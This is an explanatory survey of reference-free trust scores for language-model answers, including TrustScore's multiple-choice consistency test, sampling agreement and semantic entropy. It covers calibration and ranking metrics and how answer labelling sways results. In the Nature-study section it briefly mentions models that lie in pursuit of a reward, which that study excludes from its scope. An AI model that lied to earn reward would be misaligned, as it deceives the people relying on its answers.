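# Reference-free trust scores for language-model answers, compared with self-reported confidence

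## What a trust score is and how it is tested

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a passage one word or word piece at a time. It answers questions in the same way, by writing a likely continuation. Its answers are nearly always fluent and often right, but the wrong ones read much like the right ones. In *TrustScore*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) locate this problem in closed-book question answering, where the model uses only what it stored in its parameters during training. A non-expert who asks when a minor bridge opened, with no passage to compare the answer with, can hardly tell a mistake from a fact.

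A *trust score* is a number for one response that should be higher the more likely the response is to be correct. Researchers mark model output against a *reference answer* (or "gold answer"), meaning a known correct answer. A *reference-free* score doesn't need a reference answer when it is used, but its developers may have used reference answers to train the method, and they need them to test whether it works.

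The obvious alternative to a trust score is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. The model's reply, in a number or in words, is its *self-reported confidence*. Many researchers call this verbalized confidence, including Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*. It adds a few words of output and works with any model that can follow the instruction. Strictly speaking, it is also reference-free, but the model generates it as text, just as it generated the answer. A trust score instead comes from an outside procedure that uses the model's repeated behaviour, its probabilities, its inner workings or some external evidence.

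### Four things a high score can mean

A high trust score can mean that the answer is true, that a supplied document supports it, that the model would produce the same answer again, or only that the model's self-reported confidence is high. Users want to know whether the answer is true, but this can't be measured directly without a reference answer. A reference-free method therefore measures something else, and its usefulness depends on how closely that measure correlates with truth.

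In a hypothetical example, a user asks two models when a bridge opened. The correct year is 1901. The first model answers 1911 and says it is 95% sure. A local-history leaflet also gives 1911, which is a misprint. When the user asks ten more times, the model answers 1911 only twice and gives various other years the rest of the time. The second model answers 1921 all ten times, also with 95% confidence, but the leaflet contradicts it. A score based on repetition is low for the first answer and high for the second, while a check against the leaflet ranks them the other way round. Self-reported confidence rates the two wrong answers equally.

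Researchers call support from a supplied document *faithfulness*, to distinguish it from truth. The second model's answer of 1921 is a *consistent error*, a wrong answer that a model gives nearly every time, so repeating the question will not expose it. Zheng and colleagues' score also tests consistency, by recording whether the model picks its earlier answer from a list that includes altered versions. They treat this consistency as necessary for an answer to match what the model learned in training, which is a modest claim because a model can learn falsehoods.

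### Three levels of access

The trust scores a user can compute also depend on how much access the model's owner allows. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 16 methods for detecting hallucinations (fluent output that is false or unsupported) and sorts them by the access they require.

- *Black-box* methods use text alone. Self-reported confidence is one. Another is to draw several answers to the same question and compare them, which anyone with a chat window could do by hand.
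- *Grey-box* methods also use token probabilities. A token is a word or word piece, and at each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. From these numbers one can work out how probable the whole answer was, or how much probability the model puts on the word "True" when someone asks it whether a proposed answer is correct.
- *White-box* methods use internal activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes on its way to each token. A typical method trains a small classifier, a *probe*, to predict from those numbers whether the answer is right. This takes a copy of the model that the user can run and open up.

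The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same three levels, but *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses only two and counts token probabilities as white-box, along with activations. Readers who see a claim that white-box methods do well should check which definition applies.

The middle level is the least dependable. Most people reach the large commercial models through an API, which lets their own programs send questions and receive answers. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, describes an API that returned the logarithm of the probability of each output token and, on request, up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. Newer models often return less. A post in the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reproduces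 an error message saying that reasoning models do not support the feature. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports getting no log probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still supplied them. These are users' reports, and the companies may change course, but they are consistent with *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which says that outsiders get only the text from many mainstream models.

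### Calibration, ranking and what is left after withholding

Suppose a method has scored a batch of answers, and someone has marked each answer right or wrong. There are several ways to judge the scores, and these can lead to completely different conclusions.

*Calibration* is the match between scores and frequencies. Write $C$ for the score. A method is calibrated if

$$P(\text{the answer is correct} \mid C = c) = c$$

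for every $c$ between 0 and 1, so that of the answers with a score of 0.8, 80% are right. No test set has enough answers at exactly 0.83 to check this value by value. Researchers therefore sort the $n$ answers into bins of similar score and compute the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their mean score. Zero is the best possible value. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use ten bins of equal width, while Yang and colleagues use twenty.

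ECE treats the score as a probability, while *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses only the order of the scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues, like many others, score the risk of hallucination instead of trust, so wrong answers should score higher. This reversal does not change the AUROC.

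Suppose six of ten answers are right. Score A is 0.6 for all ten. Score B is 0.99 for each right answer and 0.95 for each wrong one.

With Score A, all ten answers fall into one bin, where the mean score and the share of right answers are both 0.6. The ECE is therefore 0, which means the score is perfectly calibrated. But Score A cannot distinguish any answer from another. All 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

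With Score B the right answer wins all 24 pairs and the AUROC is 1. But all ten scores lie in the top bin, from 0.9 to 1, where the mean score is (6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.974 against an accuracy of 0.6. The ECE is 0.374, which is dreadful. (Bins fine enough to part 0.95 from 0.99 would make it 0.386, because the slight underconfidence on the right answers would no longer cancel some of the overconfidence on the wrong ones.)

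| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the six right answers | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Score of the four wrong answers | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.374 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pearson's r with the right/wrong labels | undefined | 1 |
| Average error among kept answers | 0.4 | 0.113 |

Score B is more useful than Score A, because a cut-off at 0.97 perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones, while no rescaling will get any information out of Score A. But finding that cut-off takes marked answers, and a user who trusts anything above 0.9 would accept all ten answers under Score B, four of them wrong. Yang and colleagues generalize the point about Score A, noting that a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but barely informative. They therefore report, beside the ECE, how many distinct scores a method gives and how widely the scores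 vary.

Zheng and colleagues measure how well scores correlate with human labels. People mark each answer as correct (1) or incorrect (0), and Pearson's r gives the strength of the straight-line relation between those marks and the scores, from −1 to 1. Like AUROC, r is unaffected by Score B's numbers being far too high. It is undefined for Score A, because Score A never varies. In Zheng and colleagues' own tests, r was also undefined for two of the three models when the score was exact match, a reference-based baseline that gives 1 only when the answer is identical to the reference. None of those two models' full-sentence answers was identical to the short reference, so every score was 0.

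In practice, a system often shows only the answers that score well and holds back the rest. Kim and Kang evaluate this with the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rates for the highest-scoring answer, the top two, the top three, and so on up to all of them. Under Score B the error rate stays at zero for the first six answers and then climbs through 1/7, 2/8 and 3/9 to 4/10, for an average of 0.113. Under Score A the order is arbitrary, so the expected error rate is 0.4 at every stage. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) plots accuracy instead of error, so higher is better. Unlike AUROC, both measures also depend on the model's accuracy, because a more accurate model leaves fewer errors among the kept answers even if the score ranks them no better.

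### Who marks the test answers

All of these measures need a right-or-wrong label for every test answer, and the labels nearly always come from reference answers. The same trust score can therefore appear to perform well or badly on the same answers, depending on who or what labelled them.

Comparing strings is the marking method that takes the least compute. Kim and Kang count an answer as correct if, after tidying, it equals a reference answer or one of the two contains the other. When they required an exact match, average accuracy for the same answers fell from 0.493 to 0.387. Other papers use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and reference share in the same order, even if the words aren't adjacent. These papers then set a threshold for "correct". In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026)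 found that some papers set it at 0.3 and others at 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the choice of labels matters. It tested existing scores once with ROUGE-L labels, which are based on word overlap, and once with labels from a *judge model*, a language model that grades responses. On Mistral-7B's answers to real search queries, perplexity, which is computed directly from the token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's. (The paper's headline drop of 45.9% divides by the lower figure; relative to the higher one, the drop is 31%.) Semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers scatter over different meanings, fell from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same data, so which of the two methods scored higher depended on the labels. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, perplexity fell only from 0.709 to 0.700, so the large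 drop for Mistral could not have been predicted from the Llama result.

Three human annotators marked 200 of the Mistral answers and mostly agreed with the judge model. They agreed that 40% of the answers ROUGE-L labels as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge model labels as wrong. The researchers chose a sample with many cases where the two label sources conflict, which probably widens the gap. ROUGE-L mislabels answers partly because a long correct answer shares only a small fraction of its words with a short reference. Any score that tracks length will therefore seem to detect errors when tested against ROUGE-L labels.

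A judge model is not enough by itself, because someone has to define what counts as wrong. Valjakka and colleagues set out two criteria that benchmarks tend to mix up. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is false. If the reference for the bridge is "1901" and the answer is "1901, in place of a wooden footbridge", the claim about the footbridge makes the answer a hallucination under reference faithfulness, even if the claim is true.

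A human annotator marked 900 answers from three small open models for factual correctness, and a second annotator independently marked 300 of them. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Language models then did the same job under different instructions. With a faithfulness-style instruction, GPT-5.4 marked as hallucinations 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human had passed, for a kappa of 0.02. With an instruction that allows correct additions, its kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, apparently because it read the first instruction more loosely. Both models are very capable, so the low agreement came from the wording of the instruction rather than a lack of capability. A trust score that correctly rated those 144 answers as trustworthy would have been counted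 as wrong if tested against GPT-5.4's first set of labels.

Human marking has some of these problems too, since the reference answers can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues found some incorrect reference answers in their pilot, and told their annotators to use the references as a guide and search the web as well. How to label refusals is another problem. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, while Li and colleagues, who use GPT-4o-mini to label responses given the reference answers, exclude such responses from the test.

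The reference answer can also leak into the score. Kim and Kang insist that the score and the label must both refer to the model's own answer. They found that using the token probability of the reference answer instead raised average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.617 when the only context was the question, but a user without the reference answer could not compute that score.

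## Whether the model chooses its own answer again

A user who has no reference answer can test a model's answer by giving it back to the model as one option in a multiple-choice question. If the model picks a different option, it has contradicted itself, which is a reason to doubt the answer. Zheng and colleagues presented TrustScore, which turns this test into a number, at a workshop of the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference. They call the property it tests *behavioural consistency*.

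### How TrustScore works

The model first answers the question in a full sentence. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the question is when Lionel Richie's "All Night Long" came out, and the model answers, "All night long came out in 1983."

A program then writes altered versions of that sentence, called *distractors*, each with one word or name replaced. To target the most informative word, it gives priority to words that appear only in the answer. It then ranks names above nouns and numbers, and those above verbs and adjectives. The song title is already in the question, so the program changes the year.

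For a name, the program searches DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, for other entries of the same type, so that one basketball player replaces another. If it finds too few, it uses words that tend to appear in similar contexts and, as a last resort, random words of the same part of speech.

The program now gives the model the question again with five options: the song came out in 1975, 1986, 1983 or 1999, or "None of the above". If the model picks 1983, the program makes another list with different distractors, for up to ten rounds. If the model picks anything else, the test stops and the score is 0. The score is 1 if the model picks 1983 in all ten rounds.

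The models run at their most predictable setting, so the same list should produce the same choice every time. Any change in the choice therefore comes from changes to the list. Methods that compare repeated answers rely instead on randomness in the model's output.

Requiring a model to choose its own answer in all ten rounds is strict. If it did so with probability 0.9 in each round, independently, it would pass with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At 0.99 per round, it would pass with probability of about 0.90.

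Some distractors are too easy to reject, and others are too close to the correct answer. When the model answers that King Solomon built the first temple in Jerusalem, one of the alternatives is Mohammad Hatta, Indonesia's first vice-president. A model can reject him while knowing almost nothing about the temple. In a solved example in the instructions, the correct option is "English rock band the Outfield" and a distractor is "English Power pop band the Outfield", although both descriptions are arguably true. A model that switched between them would fail the test without contradicting itself.

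Another solved example has conflicting answers in the two sets of instructions. The instructions for first answering questions include a sample answer stating that Germany tops the FIFA football rankings. The multiple-choice instructions repeat the question with Germany as an option, but the sample answer is "None of above". The example therefore demonstrates rejecting an earlier answer, which is the behaviour the test penalizes. Nobody has measured whether this matters.

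### Adding an evidence check

TrustScore also has an optional second part that looks for outside evidence. A keyword search retrieves ten Wikipedia passages, and GPT-3.5 judges whether they support the answer, contradict it or do neither. The combined score has six levels:

| Wikipedia passages | Model keeps its choice | Model changes its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Support the answer | 1 | 0.8 |
| Do neither | 0.6 | 0.4 |
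| Contradict the answer | 0.2 | 0 |

Evidence always takes priority over consistency, so a supported answer that the model does not choose again scores far above a contradicted answer that it does. Zheng and colleagues chose the six values to reflect this order and describe TrustScore as a relative score, so the values are not calibrated probabilities.

### How well it matched human labels

To test the method, Zheng and colleagues built MixedQA, a dataset of 1,000 questions, with 200 from each of five existing datasets: Natural Questions, WebQuestions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA. FLAN-T5-XXL, LLaMA-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo each answered every question. Two annotators divided the questions and marked the 3,000 answers as correct or incorrect. Both marked a pilot set of fifty examples, where their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89).

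The table gives Pearson's r between each score and the human labels. GPTScore, one of the baselines, uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text.

| Score | FLAN-T5 | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice test alone | 0.313 | 0.133 | 0.353 |
| Evidence check alone | 0.593 | 0.533 | 0.449 |
| Choice test and evidence check | 0.613 | 0.539 | 0.484 |
| GPTScore, question only | −0.055 | −0.081 | −0.139 |
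| GPTScore with Wikipedia evidence | 0.075 | 0.186 | 0.024 |
| GPTScore with the reference answer | 0.610 | 0.575 | 0.453 |

The choice test beat every other score that used neither evidence nor a reference answer, but the only others were versions of GPTScore and BARTScore that compare the answer with the question, and their correlations were all negative. On GPT-3.5's answers, the choice test also beat four scores that did use the reference answer, including BERTScore (0.087) and METEOR (0.106), though GPT-3.5's long and varied answers put those scores at a disadvantage.

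The evidence check accounts for most of the combined score's success. Adding the choice test to it raised the correlation by 0.020 for FLAN-T5, 0.006 for LLaMA and 0.035 for GPT-3.5. The gain for LLaMA is small enough to be noise. In the GPT-3.5 test, the same model gave the answers and assessed the evidence for them.

### What a correlation of 0.35 looks like

The counts below are invented. They show what a pass-or-fail score with a correlation of about 0.35 could look like if half of 1,000 answers were right.

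| Invented example | Pass (score 1) | Fail (score 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 175 | 325 | 500 |

Here 70% of the right answers pass, and so do 35% of the wrong ones. Write $t$ and $f$ for these two pass rates, $\pi$ for the share of all answers that are right, and $s$ for the share that pass. For a pass-or-fail score,

$$r = (t-f)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{s(1-s)}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t-f}{2}$$

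With $t = 0.70$, $f = 0.35$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $s = 0.525$, the correlation is 0.35 and the AUROC is 0.675.

Suppose a system shows users only the answers that pass. The error rate among the answers shown falls from 50% to 33%, but the system also withholds 150 right answers. LLaMA's correlation of 0.133 would give a much worse result. With half the answers right and half passing, the AUROC would be about 0.57, not far above chance.

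The abstract describes TrustScore's correlations with human judgement as "strong". That is defensible for the combined score, at least on FLAN-T5's answers, where r is 0.613, but not for the choice test alone, whose best correlation is 0.353. At that correlation, a straight-line fit to the choice test accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the human labels (r² = 0.12). This matters because Zheng and colleagues recommend the choice test for cases where no evidence is available, and the combined score doesn't help in those cases.

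### Does a model always choose what it knows?

The choice test rests on the claim that consistency is necessary for knowledge. Spelled out, the argument for distrusting an answer that fails is:

1. If an answer reflects what the model learned, the model will choose it again over altered versions.
2. The model chose something else.
3. So the answer does not reflect what the model learned.
4. Answers that do not reflect what the model learned are less likely to be true.
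5. So this answer deserves less trust.

The first premise is doubtful, because a model can change its choice for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as the order of the options. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four models multiple-choice questions and rotated the options through every position. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice at least once on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%, Qwen2.5-7B on 31% and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the rates ranged from 6% to 30%.

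Some of these changes must come from guessing on questions where the model knew nothing. But Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 84% of the MMLU questions correctly and kept the same choice on only 77%, so on at least 7% of the questions it gave the right answer in one order and a different answer in another. A few of those right answers may have been lucky, but it would be surprising if they all were.

Hanna and Feng also found that stability can improve without accuracy improving. They had GPT-4.1 mini write a free answer without seeing the options, and a language model then matched that answer to one of them. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's rate of changed choices on MMLU fell by 7.6 percentage points, but its accuracy hardly changed.

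Some models also fail to choose their own answer again because they are bad at multiple choice. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) had models choose among answers they had generated themselves. On TriviaQA questions, 25.8% of LLaMA-2 7B's replies were invalid, meaning they selected none of the options. Asking the model to write out its chosen answer instead of giving a number slightly raised that share. The paper singled out this case for its high invalid rate, so it is not typical, but it shows that a failed choice can be a failure to follow instructions.

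The best evidence on the first premise comes from *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2024), a follow-up by three of TrustScore's four creators. They replaced the pass-or-fail score with the fraction of 20 rounds in which a model picks its original answer. They also replaced "None of the above" with an "unsure" option and had GPT-3.5 write the distractors. They tested 26 models on 3,000 questions whose answers should have been in the training data and 3,000 whose answers no model could have learned. Many of the second set are about invented people, for example where they were born.

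The table shows how often four of the models chose their own answer again when the prompt included four solved examples. A model picking at random among the five options would choose its own answer 20% of the time.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Answers to unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 40% | 25% | 23% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 80% | 36% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 57% | 20% |
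| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 93% | 75% | 43% |

When LLaMA 7B had answered a question correctly, it chose that answer again only 40% of the time. It had answered 42% of the open questions correctly, which it could not have done by guessing, so it must have known many answers that it then failed to choose. This model, at least, can know an answer without choosing it consistently. That inconsistency also helps explain the correlation of 0.133 in the original test, which Zheng and colleagues attributed to LLaMA being a base model, without extra training to follow instructions.

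Models choose their right answers again more often than their wrong ones, so the premise still holds in a weaker form. This is enough to make the test informative, but a failure only lowers the probability that the answer is right, by an amount that depends on the model.

### Why wrong answers pass

Even if consistency were necessary for knowledge, passing the test would not show that an answer is true. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an answer the model chose through an infinite number of rounds would be "genuinely rooted" in its knowledge, but a wrong answer that the model chose every time would also pass.

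A model can also repeat an answer without having learned it. On the unanswerable questions, Llama 3 Instruct 70B repeated its choice 43% of the time, about twice the chance rate. Some of this repetition must come from the wording of the question and the options. For example, the model might choose a made-up birthplace each time because it suits the person's name.

The way TrustScore builds its lists makes this more likely. Suppose the model said that "All Night Long" came out in 1985, and the distractors were 1975, 1986 and 1999. All four years are wrong, so the only correct choice is "None of the above". The right year would appear only if the program picked it by chance as a replacement.

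Language models have often avoided choosing "none of the above". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that even a model with 52 billion parameters was biased against it. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the correct option with "None of the above" and found that most models consistently failed to select it, with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o-mini as the exceptions. Its hypothesis is that models pick the least incorrect option. If so, a model will keep choosing its own wrong answer whenever the distractors look worse, and distractors like Mohammad Hatta nearly always look worse.

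Newer models may be better at rejecting their own wrong answers. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests whether models can write historically plausible answers, reused models' answers that had scored below 0.5 as distractors in multiple-choice questions. All the reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, could reject their own wrong answers. But a distractor normally appears beside a correct option, and spotting a correct answer is easier than noticing that none is present, so the result doesn't show that reasoning models would reject their errors in TrustScore's lists.

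Greater ability may not solve the problem either. In the follow-up, larger models were more consistent on both right and wrong answers, and the correlation between the two kinds of consistency was 0.78 across the 26 models. A trust score depends on the gap between the two. In the table above, that gap is 43 percentage points for FLAN-T5 and 19 for Llama 3 Instruct 70B, which is far more consistent overall.

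### What the original test left out

FLAN-T5, LLaMA-7B and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the MixedQA test on current models. The questions have short factual answers, and Zheng and colleagues leave longer ones to future work. Changing one word is a sensible way to challenge "All night long came out in 1983", but a page of medical advice contains dozens of claims, each needing its own test.

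The choice of questions also limits the results. Zheng and colleagues removed yes-or-no questions and comparisons. They also removed every question to which any of the three models gave a blank, repetitive or "I don't know" reply, since such replies contain no claim to check. This leaves out many questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where users may most need a trust score. These exclusions could have raised or lowered the correlations.

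Zheng and colleagues never asked the models how confident they were, which is the most important omission for comparing trust scores with self-reports. TrustScore needs up to ten extra multiple-choice questions per answer, while a self-report needs at most one, so TrustScore should have to perform better to justify the extra questions. No published study seems to have run both on the same answers.

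The most closely related work combines the two ideas. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have the model generate alternative answers and then rate its confidence in each one separately. If it is 60% confident that an actor was born in 1980 and also 60% confident that he was born in 1990, the ratings add up to 120%, so at least one is too high. Their method, DINCO, divides the confidence in the original answer by the total, which here gives 50%, and averages the result with a measure of agreement among repeated answers.

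On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the division step alone raised the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's confidence from 0.817 to 0.853 and lowered its ECE from 0.240 to 0.171. Confidence here was the probability that the model gave to "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether the answer was correct. Alternatives can therefore add information that a single rating lacks. But Wang and Stengel-Eskin's main experiments do not include TrustScore as a baseline, and DINCO never puts the alternatives side by side, so its results are weak evidence about whether TrustScore's multiple-choice format would do as well.

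In the same experiment, Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared the answer that Qwen3-8B was most likely to write for each question with the one it rated most likely to be correct. The two matched on 592 of the 1,000 questions, which is another reason to doubt that models always choose the answers they produce.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that "behavioral consistency" detects failures better than self-reported confidence does. In that paper, the term means agreement across separate runs of an AI agent on the same task. No run involves choosing an earlier answer from a list, so the result does not supply the missing comparison, despite the similar name.

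## Agreement among repeated answers

TrustScore shows a model its earlier answer in a list of alternatives. A simpler test is to ask the model the same question several times, without showing it its earlier answers, and compare the results. The more the answers agree in meaning (their *sampling agreement*), the higher the trust score.

Repeated answers can differ because a program draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model gives. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Lionel Messi is a". Messi probably appears many times in the training text, so "footballer" gets most of the probability and nearly every draw produces it. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so repeated draws give different ones.

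If a model gives one answer with probability 0.95, two draws will both produce it about 90% of the time. If the question asks for a year and the model spreads its probability evenly over twenty plausible ones, two draws will match only 5% of the time. Disagreement is therefore good evidence that the model has no settled answer. How strongly agreement suggests that an answer is correct depends on how often models settle on wrong answers.

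### Checking each sentence against fresh samples

SelfCheckGPT applies this idea to answers several sentences long. The model generates its main answer at its most predictable setting, then generates 20 more with randomness. In the version that worked best, ChatGPT compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples and answers "yes" if the sample supports the sentence or "no" if it doesn't. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's hallucination score. If 17 of the 20 samples fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.85. The passage's score is the average of its sentence scores.

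To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators marked each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate, partly wrong or entirely wrong. For the 201 sentences marked by two annotators, agreement (kappa) was 0.595 on the three labels and 0.748 when the two kinds of error were combined.

The passage scores correlated with the human ratings at r = 0.783, compared with 0.578 for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. When Manakul and colleagues compared the sentences with the real Wikipedia paragraph instead of the samples, r rose to 0.859, so the samples provided much of the benefit of a reference document.

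These correlations aren't comparable with the much lower 0.353 for TrustScore's choice test. Averaging over about eight sentences removes much of the noise in both the scores and the ratings, while TrustScore was tested against a single right-or-wrong mark. The results are also dated. Only 27% of GPT-3's sentences were accurate, and a score that does well on such text may do worse when errors are rare.

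### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023. The method draws several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and computes how widely the probability spreads over the groups. It counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, while a comparison of wording would count them as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the method further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

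Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the answers "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test. The program uses a language model to check entailment. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

The method groups two answers together only if each entails the other, which can be too strict. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model generates 1 October 1998 as the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, and some of the samples give only "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method splits the answers into two groups and flags a correct answer as unreliable.

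The probability of one answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a group $c$ is the sum over the answers in it:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of this distribution over meanings:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

A model can give too many different answers to list, so the estimate uses only the sampled answers and rescales the group probabilities to add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues also average the log probabilities over the tokens, so that answers don't get low probabilities just because they are long. If the API doesn't provide token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$. This discrete version needs only text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

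Take the bridge that opened in 1901, and suppose that six of ten samples say 1901, three say 1911 and one says 1921. The discrete version gives

$$\text{SE} = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.898 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural ones. High entropy means low trust.

| Ten sampled answers (1901 is correct) | Semantic entropy, nats |
|---|---|
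| Ten say 1901 | 0 |
| Ten say 1921 | 0 |
| Six say 1901, three say 1911, one says 1921 | 0.898 |
| Six say 1911, three say 1901, one says 1921 | 0.898 |
| Ten different years | 2.303 |

Ten identical wrong answers get the best possible score, because the formula has no term for truth.

The table also shows that semantic entropy scores the question, not any particular answer. With the 6/3/1 split, the score is the same whether the user sees 1901 or 1921. A simple alternative is the share of samples that agree with the answer shown, which would be 0.6 for 1901 and 0.1 for 1921.

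### What the *Nature* study tested

Farquhar and colleagues used five question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and school mathematics. They made the questions harder by removing any passages that contained the answers. Six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered 400 test questions from each set in single sentences. For every question, they drew ten answers to compute the entropy, plus a separate, less random answer to be marked right or wrong.

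Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. The average was 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, 0.698 for P(True) (the score based on the probability of the word "True"), and 0.687 for a probe.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. They explicitly exclude mistakes learned from bad training data, lies in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning.

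The test counted every wrong answer, including those the method can't be expected to catch, so 0.790 probably understates how well it detects confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy beat the probe, which could in principle learn to spot any kind of error. But the probe may have been weak, since it was a logistic regression with 400 training examples per question set.

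### Errors that the model repeats

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) examined how common consistent errors are among the answers rated safest by semantic entropy in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.844 for Qwen3 4B, 0.823 for Ministral 8B and 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B.

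Most of these figures are respectable, but many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. A method with a good AUROC can therefore still be useless for telling right from wrong among the answers it rates highest, which is a problem for a system that shows only its safest answers.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of them are wrong. If the system shows only these answers, its error rate is 15%. Zero is the lowest possible entropy, so the operator can't set a stricter cut-off to remove the 60 wrong answers and would have to withhold every answer to get the error rate down to 5%.

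Phillips and colleagues found such a floor in practice. On BioASQ's biomedical questions, no entropy-based score could get Ministral's error rate down to 15% while the system still answered a useful share of the questions. They also chose cut-offs to meet target error rates on one set of questions, then applied them to new questions. For strict targets, the error rate on the new questions was well above the target.

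Their remedy adds a probe trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The probe gives different scores to answers that all have zero entropy, and for Qwen it beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.888. This is some evidence against the inference in the *Nature* study, at least for Qwen. Combining the probe with semantic entropy improved most results, but on MedicalQA, the hardest set, it didn't reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. All the models were small and all the answers short, so we don't know how large the problem is in the largest current models.

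A model is more likely to repeat the same error on some kinds of question. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on 31 measurements, most of them comparisons among repeated or rephrased answers from Mistral-7B. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.541 on yes-or-no questions and 0.563 on SQuAD 2.0, a set that includes unanswerable questions. The paper reports that Mistral kept making up answers on SQuAD 2.0 and showed no uncertainty. Two random guesses at a yes-or-no question agree half the time, so agreement on such questions carries little information.

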